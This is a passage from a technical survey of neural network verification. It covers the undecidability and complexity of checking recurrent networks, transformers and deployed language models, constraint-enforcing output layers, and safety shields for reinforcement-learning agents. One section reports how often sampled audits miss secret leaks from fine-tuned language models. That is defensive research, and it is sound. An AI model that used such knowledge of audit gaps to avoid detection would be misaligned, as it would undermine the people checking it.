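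In practice, rounding also makes linear programming, verifiers' best tool, work badly, because a quantised unit's output rises in many small steps. Henzinger and colleagues translated networks into formulas for a solver that works with bits. They tested whether small changes to images of handwritten digits could alter the answers of a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters. Their method settled every case when each pixel could change by at most 1, and 55.7% of cases when it could change by up to 4. An earlier translation with the same underlying SAT solver settled 92.9% and 1.0% respectively. Most of the improvement came from first calculating each unit's range, which often showed that a cut-off could never apply.

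### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it at every step by applying the same layer to the current state and the next symbol. A spam filter might read an email this way and flag it if the final output is at least ½. The simplest question about such a filter is whether it flags any string at all. Bollig proves that no algorithm can answer this for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units, a sigmoid output and exact arithmetic.

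The proof uses a probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them at random as it reads symbols. The following automaton has two states, A and B, and starts in A.

| Symbol | If in A | If in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay in A | Move to A or stay in B, with probability ½ each |
| 1 | Stay in A or move to B, with probability ½ each | Stay in B |

Let p be the probability of being in B. Reading 0 changes p to p/2, and reading 1 changes it to ½ + p/2. Starting from p = 0, the string 110 gives the values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, which has the string reversed after the point. Each new symbol moves the earlier ones one place to the right, so this two-state machine stores everything it has read in one probability.

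The next ingredient is a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. We are given a set of tiles, each with one string on its top half and another on its bottom half, and must decide whether some row of them, with repeats allowed, has the same text along the top as along the bottom. For example, if tile X has 1 on top and 10 below, and tile Y has 01 on top and 1 below, the row XY reads 101 along both halves. Some sets of tiles have only very long solutions and others have none, and no algorithm can always tell the two apart.

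Bollig turns the puzzle into a question about automata by having one copy of the two-state automaton read the top strings and another read the bottom strings. The copies are in B with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Strings that differ only in leading zeros would give the same probability, so he first replaces every 0 with 10 and every 1 with 11. With this encoding, p₁ equals p₂ exactly when the top and bottom texts are the same.

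A larger automaton begins with a fair coin toss. On heads it runs the first copy and accepts if it ends in B, and on tails it runs the second and accepts if it ends in A. Its probability of accepting is

q = ½ × p₁ + ½ × (1 − p₂),

which is exactly ½ when the texts match. The filter needs a condition of the form "at least", not "exactly". Running two independent copies of this automaton, and accepting when the first accepts and the second does not, gives the probability q × (1 − q). This is never more than ¼ and reaches ¼ only if q is ½. Some string therefore has an acceptance probability of at least ¼ exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

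Finally, a recurrent network has to reproduce these probabilities. The updates are linear but differ from symbol to symbol, and the network has only one set of weights. Bollig gives it one unit for each pair of a state and a most recent symbol. At each step, a unit adds up the probabilities of moving into its state and subtracts 1, and the input adds the 1 back only for units whose symbol matches the one just read. The other units get a value of 0 or less, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output unit computes the sigmoid of the acceptance probability minus ¼, which is at least ½ exactly when the probability is at least ¼.

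An algorithm that decides whether such a network accepts at least one string would therefore solve Post's puzzle. The specification is a single inequality on one output. The problem is undecidable because the hidden state can hold a number with as many digits as the input has symbols, and inputs can be arbitrarily long.

Real recurrent networks store numbers with limited precision. If the automaton stored p with only eight binary digits, it would lose the first symbol when it read the ninth. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. An algorithm can decide whether such a network accepts any input by exploring these states while storing only one state and a counter at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE. But a network with 1,000 hidden values of 16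 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to visit one by one.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, replace the hidden state with attention. For each position in the text, each layer scores the other positions and takes a weighted average of their contents. Practical models usually convert these scores to weights with softmax, which gives every position some weight. Theorists often use hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

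In 2019, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* proved that transformers that generate output step by step can simulate any computer program, given exact arithmetic and numbers that mark each position. The construction needs only one encoder layer to read the input and three decoder layers to write the output. Most questions about such a model's eventual output are therefore undecidable.

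*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines encoders alone, which read a text and give one verdict. It studies whether any text makes the encoder output 1 (accept). A verifier could use this to check a rule such as "the encoder accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a value" by searching for an accepted text that breaks it.

They prove that the question is undecidable for encoders with hardmax attention, scores computed by a small ReLU network, and embeddings that include each position's number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. The proof encodes a tiling problem, which asks whether a finite set of square tiles, with rules about which may stand side by side and which may stand one above another, can fill a triangle whose rows contain one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on. The first and last tiles are fixed, but the number of rows is not. No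 algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles.

A text can list the triangle row by row. Counting from 0, the rows start at positions 0, 1, 3 and 6, which are the sums the embedding provides, so two layers can work out each tile's row and column. A third layer checks the rules, using one attention head to compare each tile with the next one and another to compare it with the tile below. For example, the tile in row 2, column 1 is at position 4, and the tile below it is at position 4 + 3 = 7. The scoring network can give exactly that position the highest score, so hardmax ignores the others. A fourth layer collects the results, and the encoder accepts only if the whole triangle obeys the rules.

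Sälzer and colleagues show that the question remains undecidable when arithmetic is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. This precision is enough for the proof because its numbers grow roughly with the square of the length. A text of a million tiles needs only about 40 bits for them. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability even for a model without position numbers, by using the number of times each symbol occurs as an unknown in a polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers.

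Two restrictions make the problem decidable. The first is a limit on the length of the text. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, where a limit of n takes n symbols. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in digits, because the accepted text can then be exponentially longer than the problem instance. Both hardness results apply to classes of encoders that include the tiling construction.

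The second restriction is a fixed number of bits for every value, however long the text. With softmax or hardmax attention and position embeddings that repeat after a fixed period, Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is in NEXPTIME. Limited precision means that the encoder cannot distinguish all long texts. If it accepts a very long text, it still accepts the text after some stretch is removed. The length of that stretch must be a multiple of the period, so that the remaining symbols keep the same embeddings. Repeating this gives an accepted text of at most exponential length. For arbitrary position embeddings, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard. Sälzer and colleagues do not prove NEXPTIME-hardness for repeating embeddings, which are more common in practice.

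Bergsträßer and colleagues find an even higher complexity for a different model. In their transformers, each position attends to exactly one other position, the leftmost or rightmost of those with the highest score, and masks can restrict attention to earlier or later positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts, which an engineer might want to check after compressing a model, is also EXPSPACE-complete. Both results hold with fixed precision.

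This does not contradict the NEXPTIME bound of Sälzer and colleagues, because their encoders have no masks and get information about order only from the repeating embeddings. With masks, a transformer can look up the nearest earlier position with a given label. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to simulate a computer with 2ᴺ memory cells. The text records the contents of the cells, each with an address of N bits, and a transformer whose size is polynomial in N checks the record. Such a computer can run for about 2 to the power 2ᴺ steps before it stops, so the shortest accepted text can be that long. For N = 10, this is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

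Fixed-precision recurrent networks can recognise every set of strings that a finite automaton can. The transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues study recognise fewer. For example, they cannot recognise the set of strings of a's with even length. They are nevertheless harder to verify, because they can describe some sets of strings far more compactly. For some small transformers, any equivalent recurrent network is at least exponentially larger, and any equivalent finite automaton is at least doubly exponentially larger. The worst-case time and memory needed for verification are measured relative to the network's size, so a more compact description makes the problem harder.

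| Transformer | Assumptions | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Hardmax, ReLU-network scores, position sums, exact or logarithmic precision | Undecidable |
| Encoder with a length limit | Hardness needs the features in the row above | NP-complete if spelled out, NEXPTIME-complete if in digits |
| Fixed-width encoder | Softmax or hardmax, repeating position embeddings | In NEXPTIME |
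| Fixed-width encoder | Arbitrary position embeddings | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer with masks | Attention to one position at a time, fixed precision | EXPSPACE-complete |

### A deployed language model

A deployed language model has finite precision and a limit on the length of its prompt, so none of the undecidability results applies to a question about a single response of limited length. In principle, an algorithm could run the model on every possible prompt, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens.

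The NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE bounds are also too pessimistic for this case, since they concern accepted texts that may be exponentially longer than the model's description. A real model's context window is usually much shorter than its list of weights, so a prompt that causes a violation is a reasonably short certificate.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, analyse this situation for a specification that forbids a model from revealing a secret. They fix a maximum prompt length, a decoding rule, and a test for leaks in the output. If decoding is deterministic, certifying that no permitted prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete, as is proving an input-output limit on a ReLU network.

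Most deployed models choose tokens at random, so the specification may instead limit the probability of a leak, for example to 1% for every prompt. Finding one leaking response no longer proves a violation, because the probability may still be below the limit. The verifier has to establish, for every prompt, what fraction of the random choices lead to a leak. Feng and Stiller prove that this problem is complete for co-NP^PP, a class that combines "for all" with counting. The class contains the polynomial hierarchy and lies within PSPACE. The problem is in co-NP again if the only random choice is a final draw from a table of probabilities the model has already computed. Ordinary text generation doesn't work that way, since each sampled token affects the ones after it.

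Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time algorithm for certifying some very restricted attention models. These models are deterministic, and their early layers attend only to short stretches of text before a single attention head covers the whole prompt. The algorithm also needs a fixed vocabulary, exact fractions and a choice between two output tokens. Exact certification becomes co-NP-complete with two heads in that last layer. It is also co-NP-complete with two single-head layers that each cover the whole prompt, even at logarithmic precision. Language models in use have many more layers and heads, so a general method cannot rely on the architecture alone to make the problem easy.

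Feng and Stiller also measured how often a partial search misses leaks. They fine-tuned models to contain secrets and recorded the responses to every prompt in sets of 4,096. In 30 combinations of a secret and a model, at least one prompt caused a leak. An audit of 256 randomly chosen prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of these combinations on average. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, such an audit misses it 94% of the time.

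The sets were small enough to settle the question completely, but the answer could still depend on how the model ran. Computers round floating-point sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. For one of 48 fine-tuned combinations, running prompts in batches and running them one at a time gave different verdicts on whether any prompt leaked. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every output. A certificate for a deployed model therefore has to specify how the model runs as well as its weights.

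## Output layers that satisfy constraints by construction

Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network to prove property 3 of ACAS Xu, which is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead and approaching. An engineer could instead enforce the property with a few lines of code after the network's last layer. Whenever the inputs are in the range the property covers and "clear" has the lowest score, the code raises that score to just above the next lowest. The property then holds for every network with these inputs and outputs, even an untrained one, so the 300 ReLU units don't need to be analysed. But the code guarantees only this property. When it overrides "clear", the advice becomes the one with the next lowest score, which may also be wrong.

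The usual alternative is penalty-based training, which adds a term to the training error that grows with the size of the violation. For the limit y ≤ 1, the term might be λ × ReLU(y − 1)², where the engineer chooses the weight λ. Penalties suit almost any constraint and don't slow down the trained network, but they don't guarantee that its outputs satisfy the constraint, because they act only on the training inputs. The weight is also hard to choose. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin et al., 2025) tried two values of λ on a small control problem. With the larger value, the network satisfied the constraints but gave worse solutions, and with the smaller value it violated them.

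### Linear constraints

Suppose a network's two outputs, y₁ and y₂, are shares of a budget, so neither may be negative and their sum may be at most 1. The permitted outputs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the network produces (0.8, 0.6), the total is 0.4 too high. A projection layer replaces this with the nearest permitted point, (0.6, 0.4), by subtracting 0.2 from each output. The layer is sound because it always returns a permitted point, and transparent because it leaves points already in the triangle unchanged.

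For a single inequality a·y ≤ b, the nearest point has a simple formula:

y − a × ReLU(a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

In the example, a = (1, 1), b = 1 and ‖a‖² = 2, so each output falls by 0.4/2 = 0.2. With several inequalities, correcting the outputs to satisfy one can violate another. For the proposal (1.4, 0.2), the formula gives (1.1, −0.1), which has a negative share. The nearest permitted point is (1, 0). Finding the nearest point under any set of linear inequalities is a convex problem that a solver can handle in polynomial time, but the solver has to run for every input, both in training and in use.

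*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) replaces the solver with a formula that doesn't always return the nearest point. The formula moves each violated sum exactly to its limit and leaves the other constrained sums unchanged. If the only constraints are y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0, the proposal (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.4, 0.6), because the formula keeps y₂ fixed and lowers y₁ until the sum is 1. Each constrained sum can have both a lower and an upper limit, and the limits may depend on the network's input. However, the constrained sums must be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than outputs. The formula can't handle the triangle, which constrains three sums (y₁, y₂ and y₁ + y₂) of only two outputs.

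Min and Azizan also prove that networks with their layer can approximate any constraint-satisfying function that ordinary networks can approximate. This holds because an ordinary network close to such a function breaks the constraints only slightly, so the layer changes its output only slightly. The theorem does not ensure that training will find a good approximation. The table compares the layer with penalty-based training on three tasks.

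| Task | Method | Error or cost (lower is better) | Largest violation | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a curve that must avoid certain regions | Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.15 ms |
| | HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.88 ms |
| Solve optimisation problems with 100 variables | Penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 ms |
| | HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.69 ms |
| Steer a vehicle round two obstacles | Penalty | 480 | 6.92 | 0.22 ms |
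| | HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 ms |

In the curve task, all 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2, but the test covered −2 to 2. The penalty had no effect outside the training range, and the penalised network had a larger error than an ordinary one (1.85). In the optimisation task, a conventional solver reached −14.28 but took 1,182 ms. Training with the layer took 22 minutes, compared with just over one minute for the penalty.

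In the vehicle task, a linear constraint on each output guarantees safety over time. Min and Azizan use a function h that is positive while the vehicle keeps a safe distance from an obstacle. At every moment, h may fall no faster than α × h for a fixed α, so the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero with h, and h never becomes negative. When the vehicle's dynamics are known and suitably simple, this is a linear inequality on the steering commands. Routes that obeyed it scored about 8% worse on the task's objective than those of the penalised network, which violated it.

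Grontas and colleagues compute the permitted point nearest to the network's raw output, for any convex set of permitted outputs, including sets with curved boundaries. They introduce an extra variable for each constrained sum, so that the permitted set becomes the overlap of two simple sets, the solutions of linear equations and a box of upper and lower limits. Projecting onto either set is easy, and an algorithm that alternates between them converges to the nearest point in the overlap. In practice the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds, so the equations hold but the inequalities hold only to within a small tolerance.

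In tests on optimisation problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities, a network with this layer took about 6 ms per problem, compared with 10 seconds for a conventional solver. A batch of 1,024 problems took the network 0.28 seconds and the solver about three hours. Most of the network's answers broke no constraint by more than 0.001 and were within 5% of the solver's optimum. On a single small convex problem, a specialised solver was faster, taking at most 2 ms compared with the network's 5.5 ms, but the network was again much faster on a batch of 1,024.

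*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints by repeatedly replacing them with linear approximations. The paper shows that, under certain regularity conditions, this reduces the violation below any chosen tolerance.

### Either-or constraints

Now suppose that only one of the two outputs may be active, so we add the rule "y₁ = 0 or y₂ = 0". This reduces the permitted set to two sides of the triangle. For the proposal (0.8, 0.6), the nearest point on one side is (0.8, 0), at a distance of 0.6, and the nearest on the other is (0, 0.6), at a distance of 0.8. The layer has to compare the two distances and choose (0.8, 0). The permitted set is no longer convex, because it contains (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) but not their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4).

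With k such rules, there can be 2ᵏ pieces to compare. If each rule concerns its own pair of outputs and nothing else links the pairs, the layer can still treat the pairs one at a time. It can no longer do this when linear inequalities link them. Rules of the form "y = 0 or y = 1" together with linear inequalities can express any 3SAT formula, since the clause "A or B or not C" becomes a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1. Finding even one permitted output is therefore NP-hard, and so is finding the nearest one. Sälzer and Lange needed extra pieces of network to exclude the value ½, but here the either-or rules exclude it.

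If the rules are fixed, a layer can do most of this computation before training. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) does this for networks that generate synthetic tables of data. One rule requires a house in certain Seattle-area postcodes to cost more than $400,000. The method orders the variables and eliminates them from last to first. At each step, it works out what the earlier variables must satisfy so that the eliminated variable still has a permitted value.

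For example, suppose x₅ must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and if it exceeds x₂, it must be at least x₃. A permitted value of x₅ exists only if

x₁ ≤ x₄, and either x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄.

The layer enforces these derived rules when it sets the first four variables. If their values are 1, 3, 6 and 8, x₅ may lie between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 8. The layer changes a proposed x₅ of 4 to 3, and a proposed x₅ of 5 to 6.

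Because the layer sets the variables one at a time, the result depends on their order. In the two-output example, starting with y₁ turns (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, 0), but starting with y₂ gives (0, 0.6), which is further from the original output. The number of derived rules can also grow faster than any polynomial, because each elimination combines existing rules.

Stoian and Giunchiglia tested five generators on five datasets, with and without an output layer that enforces the rules. Without the layer, between 7% and 100% of the generated rows broke at least one rule, and in 13 of the 25 cases more than half did. No rows broke a rule when the full layer was used. A layer for linear inequalities alone removed many violations, but in one case every row still broke a rule. The full layer also made the data more useful for training. Classifiers trained on the synthetic rows and tested on real ones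 had a higher F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, with the layer than without it in 19 of 20 cases.

Generating 1,000 rows took 0.05 to 0.15 seconds without the layer and 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with it. Discarding rows that break a rule and generating replacements took 0.37 to 1.54 seconds on four of the datasets. On the fifth, where every generated row broke a rule, this method produced nothing in 24 hours.

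*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) instead does this computation for each input, so it can change all the outputs together. Suppose a single output must lie between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, and the network produces 4.5. Filling the gap to make the set convex would permit 4.5. *DisjunctiveNet* therefore adds a second coordinate, the distance from 4.5, before filling the gap. The point with the smallest distance in the resulting shape has an output of 3 and a distance of 1.5, and it belongs to one of the original pieces. A linear program can find this point if the solver returns a corner of the shape.

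The method lists every way of choosing one option from each rule that applies to the input, so the linear program can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Treating each rule separately keeps the program small but loses the guarantee. In a test with up to seven rules for a cooling system, the exact layer took 28.6 ms per input and the version that treats rules separately took 25.0 ms. The difference was small because many combinations were impossible. A network trained with penalties took less than a microsecond but broke the rules much more often.

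Pal and Li also classified blood cells using rules about which genes indicate which cell types. With little training data, enforcing the rules improved accuracy. With more data, an unconstrained network became the most accurate but still broke many rules. For some cells the rules contradicted each other, so the layer passed the network's answer through unchanged. Pal and Li excluded these cells when they calculated how often the rules held.

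### Logical formulas over labels

Some networks assign many yes/no labels to one input, and a formula defines which combinations are allowed. For instance, anything labelled "cat" must also be labelled "animal". If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "animal" 0.4, picking the more likely value for each label separately yields "cat" without "animal". Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, set the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescale the rest.

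| Cat | Animal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Yes | No | 0.42 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| No | No | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The layer then picks "cat" and "animal", the most probable permitted combination. Rescaling requires the total probability of all permitted combinations, here 0.58. With 100 species and the rule that each implies "animal", there are 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 permitted combinations, but a short formula gives the total:

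p + (1 − p) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₀₀),

where p is the probability of "animal" and the others are those of the species. If "animal" is yes, the species are unrestricted and their probabilities add up to 1. If it is no, every species must be no.

This formula is a small circuit of sums and products. It works because the two parts of the sum cannot both be true and the factors in the product concern different labels. Ahmed and colleagues use standard tools to compile any logical formula into a circuit with these two properties. Computing the total then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, however many combinations the circuit represents.

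The circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula. A circuit that processes the labels in order needs a separate branch for each situation that the earlier labels can leave for the later ones. The animal example has only two such situations. For a path across a grid, the situation after a few rows includes where the path crosses into the next row and which crossings are already connected. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the width of the grid. Ahmed and colleagues report a circuit of size 10¹⁰ for paths on a 12-by-12 map.

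Better compilers cannot remove this problem entirely. If every label has a probability of ½, multiplying the total probability of the permitted combinations by 2 to the power of the number of labels gives the number of those combinations. A method that quickly compiled every formula would therefore make counting easy. Counting is #P-complete even for "if A then B" rules, so membership in one of Schaefer's easy classes does not guarantee a small circuit.

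The next table gives the share of outputs that were permitted, then the share that were exactly right. The basic penalty is based on the probability that the network's predictions satisfy the formula, computed with the same kind of circuit. The stronger version also rewards confident predictions.

| Task | No constraint | Penalty | Stronger penalty | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path in a 4-by-4 grid | 7.0%, 5.6% | 75.2%, 28.5% | 91.6%, 30.1% | 100%, 37.6% |
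| A person's ranking of four types of sushi | 2.7%, 1.0% | 69.8%, 15.0% | 96.0%, 18.2% | 100%, 20.8% |
| Cheapest path on a 12-by-12 game map | 56.9%, 55.0% | 61.2%, 59.4% | – | 100%, 78.2% |

The constraints account for only part of the gain in accuracy. The layer can also represent correlations between labels, whereas the other methods treat labels as independent once the input is known.

For larger problems, *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) returns to setting variables one at a time. Compilation time grows roughly as kʷ⁺¹, where k is the number of values a variable can take and w is the largest number of earlier variables that restrict a later one. With ten values per variable, increasing w from 2 to 6 multiplies the time by 10,000.

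On 30-by-30 game maps, CASPER gave a valid path every time, compared with 6.4% of the time for an unconstrained network. Every other method that guarantees valid paths exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. CASPER found the lowest-cost path in only 12.1% of cases, compared with 5.1% for the unconstrained network.

Konathala and colleagues benefited from using a simpler specification. They constrain a walk that may revisit cells, then delete any loops. The rules for such a walk only have to link each step to the next, whereas rules forbidding loops would have to link each step to all the others.

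### Training with the layer in place

A projection layer discards information that training could use. It maps both (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.4), so an error measured after the layer is the same for both and doesn't steer the network toward the proposal closer to that output. Konathala and colleagues prove that their layer loses part of the training signal this way. They restore it by adding a penalty on the distance between the proposal and the corrected output, which raised the share of minimum-cost paths by about one percentage point. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand less about how close such networks come to the best solution, especially when the layer changes their outputs substantially.

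The evidence is mixed on whether the layer has to be present during training. Grontas and colleagues warn that adding it afterwards can make results unstable or worse. On the 12-by-12 maps, however, a network given CASPER only after training found the minimum-cost path in 78.3% of cases, compared with 78.7% for one trained with it. When the layer was removed after training, only 60.5% of paths were valid, slightly fewer than for a network that had never had the layer, so the layer has to remain in the deployed system.

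### Properties that compare inputs

An output layer processes one input at a time. It can keep every loan score between 0 and 1, but it would still allow a score of 0.9 for one applicant and 0.2 for another who differs only in gender. Both scores are within the range, and the violation appears only when we compare them.

Robustness also compares inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) distinguishes robustness around one given input from robustness around every possible input. For one given input, we can fix the answer in advance, so robustness becomes an ordinary limit on the outputs for nearby inputs, which a layer can enforce. For robustness around every possible input, there is no list of fixed answers to compare with, so the network needs a structure that rules out large differences between the outputs for nearby inputs.

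If a protected attribute has two values, the system can run the network once with each value and average the two scores, so that switching the attribute cannot change the result. This doubles the computation and prevents the score from using the attribute. This method does not extend to robustness, because an input has infinitely many neighbours.

A ReLU network can be made monotonic by allowing no negative weights. Raising an input then never lowers the output, because each unit's output either rises or stays the same. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* explains that checking an arbitrary ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, but for a network built this way it is enough to check the signs of the weights.

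A network restricted in this way can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot fit a score that rises and then levels off. Suppose the right score equals x from x = 0 to x = 1 and stays at 1 until x = 2. A convex function's value at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2, so the network must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one of these three points. Networks that take both minima and maxima of increasing linear functions avoid this limit.

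A Lipschitz-bounded network limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. With a bound of 1, two inputs 0.01 apart give outputs at most 0.01 apart. Engineers can build such a network by scaling the weights so that no layer increases the distance between two points. ReLU units never increase that distance, so the bound holds for the whole network. However, the network cannot match a steeper change in the right answer. If the right answer goes from 0 to 1 over an input distance of 0.1, the network's output can change by only 0.1, so it must be wrong by at least 0.45 at one end.

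Bounding each layer separately can restrict a network more than the property requires. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never changes faster than x, but each of its two layers can stretch distances by a factor of √2, which gives a combined bound of 2. Scaling both layers down to a factor of 1 would make the network output |x|/2.

Projection onto a fixed convex set preserves a Lipschitz bound, because the nearest permitted points to two proposals are never further apart than the proposals. Either-or constraints can break the bound. Under the rule "y₁ = 0 or y₂ = 0", the proposals (0.71, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.71) are about 0.014 apart, but the layer sends them to (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71), which are about 1 apart.

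## Shields for reinforcement-learning agents

An output layer corrects each output separately, but some violations become unavoidable several steps before they happen. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. To prevent these violations, engineers can use a shield, a component that uses a model of the environment to determine which actions are still safe and blocks the rest.

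Shields are mostly used in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its controller, the rule it uses to choose actions. Since the agent has to explore, it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it.

### Linear temporal logic

Rules about behaviour over time are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not", including G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "at the next step". These three formulas are typical:

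- G (level ≥ 1): the water level never falls below 1.
- G (request → F reply): every request eventually gets a reply.
- G ((closed ∧ X open) → X X open): whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least two steps.

The formulas about the tank are safety properties, and the one about replies is a liveness property. Shields enforce only safety properties.

### A shield as the solution of a game

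In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treat safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds in any way the model allows. The agent wins if it never violates the specification, and a state is winning if the agent can guarantee this from there, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow is winning.

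Suppose an open valve adds 1 or 2 units of water to a tank at each step, and a closed valve lets 0 or 1 unit drain. The environment chooses the amount, and the level must stay between 1 and 3 units.

| Level | Next level if open | Next level if closed | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | Open |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | Closed |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | Closed |

Every level has an action that keeps the water within the limits, so all three levels are winning. The shield opens the valve at level 1 and closes it otherwise.

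If an opened valve must also stay open for at least two steps, the level alone no longer determines what the agent may do. Each state must also include whether the valve is closed, has just opened, or has been open for two steps or more, which makes nine states within the limits. The algorithm works backwards from the violations. In each round it removes the states where every available action might lead to a violation or to a state it has already removed.

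| Round | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just opened, level 2 or 3 | The valve must stay open, which may raise the level to 4 or 5 |
| 2 | Closed, level 1 | Staying closed may lower the level to 0, and opening leads to a state removed in round 1 |
| 3 | Closed or open for two steps, level 2 | A closed valve may lead to "closed, level 1", and an open one may raise the level to 4 |
| 4 | The other four states | Every action may lead to a violation or to a state removed in round 3 |

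No states are left, so no shield exists. Each rule is enforceable without the other, but no controller can guarantee both.

Widening the range to between 1 and 5 solves the problem. The first round removes only two of the 15 states, "just opened" at levels 4 and 5, and the second round removes none. When the valve is closed, the shield opens it only at level 1. Two open steps then raise the level to at most 5. After that, the shield requires the valve to close at level 4 or 5 but lets the agent choose at level 3.

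Alshiekh and colleagues use a larger, 100-litre tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could make it overflow.

A shield is provably sound if the model is correct, and it provably interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the environment could then force a violation. Minimal interference is weaker than transparency. In the small tank, opening the valve at level 2 would be harmless if it added only one unit, but the shield has to block it because the environment might add two.

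Computing a shield doesn't involve the agent's neural network, so the network's size doesn't matter. Verifying the network would be much harder, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a ReLU controller that acts repeatedly on an environment with real-valued states will ever reach a forbidden state.

### The cost of computing a shield

*Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) explains that the backward computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the game. An algorithm can keep a count of the safe actions left in each state and update it when a later state is removed, so it needs to process each transition only once.

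However, the game can be enormous, because its states combine the state of the environment with whatever the shield must track for each rule. The 100-litre tank gives 602 states, or roughly 100 water levels times six valve histories. If each new rule requires the shield to distinguish three situations, ten independent rules multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Each yes/no sensor can double the number of states, and six measurements with 100 possible values each have 10¹² combinations.

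Imprecise sensors can make shielding impossible. Suppose the sensor in the small tank, with limits of 1 and 3 and no rule about the valve, cannot distinguish level 1 from level 2. The valve must be open at level 1 and closed at level 2, so when the level could be either, neither action is guaranteed to be safe. The environment can always force this situation, so no shield exists. In general, the shield must track the set of states the environment might be in, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets. Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann report that solving safety games with such partial information is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time.

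A designer who also wants guarantees of liveness can compute a complete controller from the specification, a task called reactive synthesis. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, do this for a fragment of LTL called GR(1), whose central formulas have the form

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ).

"G F p" means that p is true infinitely often. The formula therefore requires the system to keep achieving all its goals if the environment keeps meeting all its assumptions. Designers can add safety rules for both the system and the environment. For example, a specification can require a lift to move at most one floor at a time, answer every call, and return to the ground floor when nobody is waiting.

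With N states, the algorithm needs at most on the order of m × n × N² steps, each of which processes a whole set of states at once. This is polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with each yes/no variable. The lift has two such variables per floor, so N is about a million for 10 floors and a trillion for 20. A GR(1) specification can have only one implication, so it cannot express several separate requirements of the form "if this user keeps asking, this user keeps getting served".

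Pnueli and Rosner (1989) studied the same task for full LTL in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*. In *Reactive Synthesis*, Piterman (2022) credits them with proving that deciding whether a suitable system exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, this decision takes doubly exponential time, or roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n.

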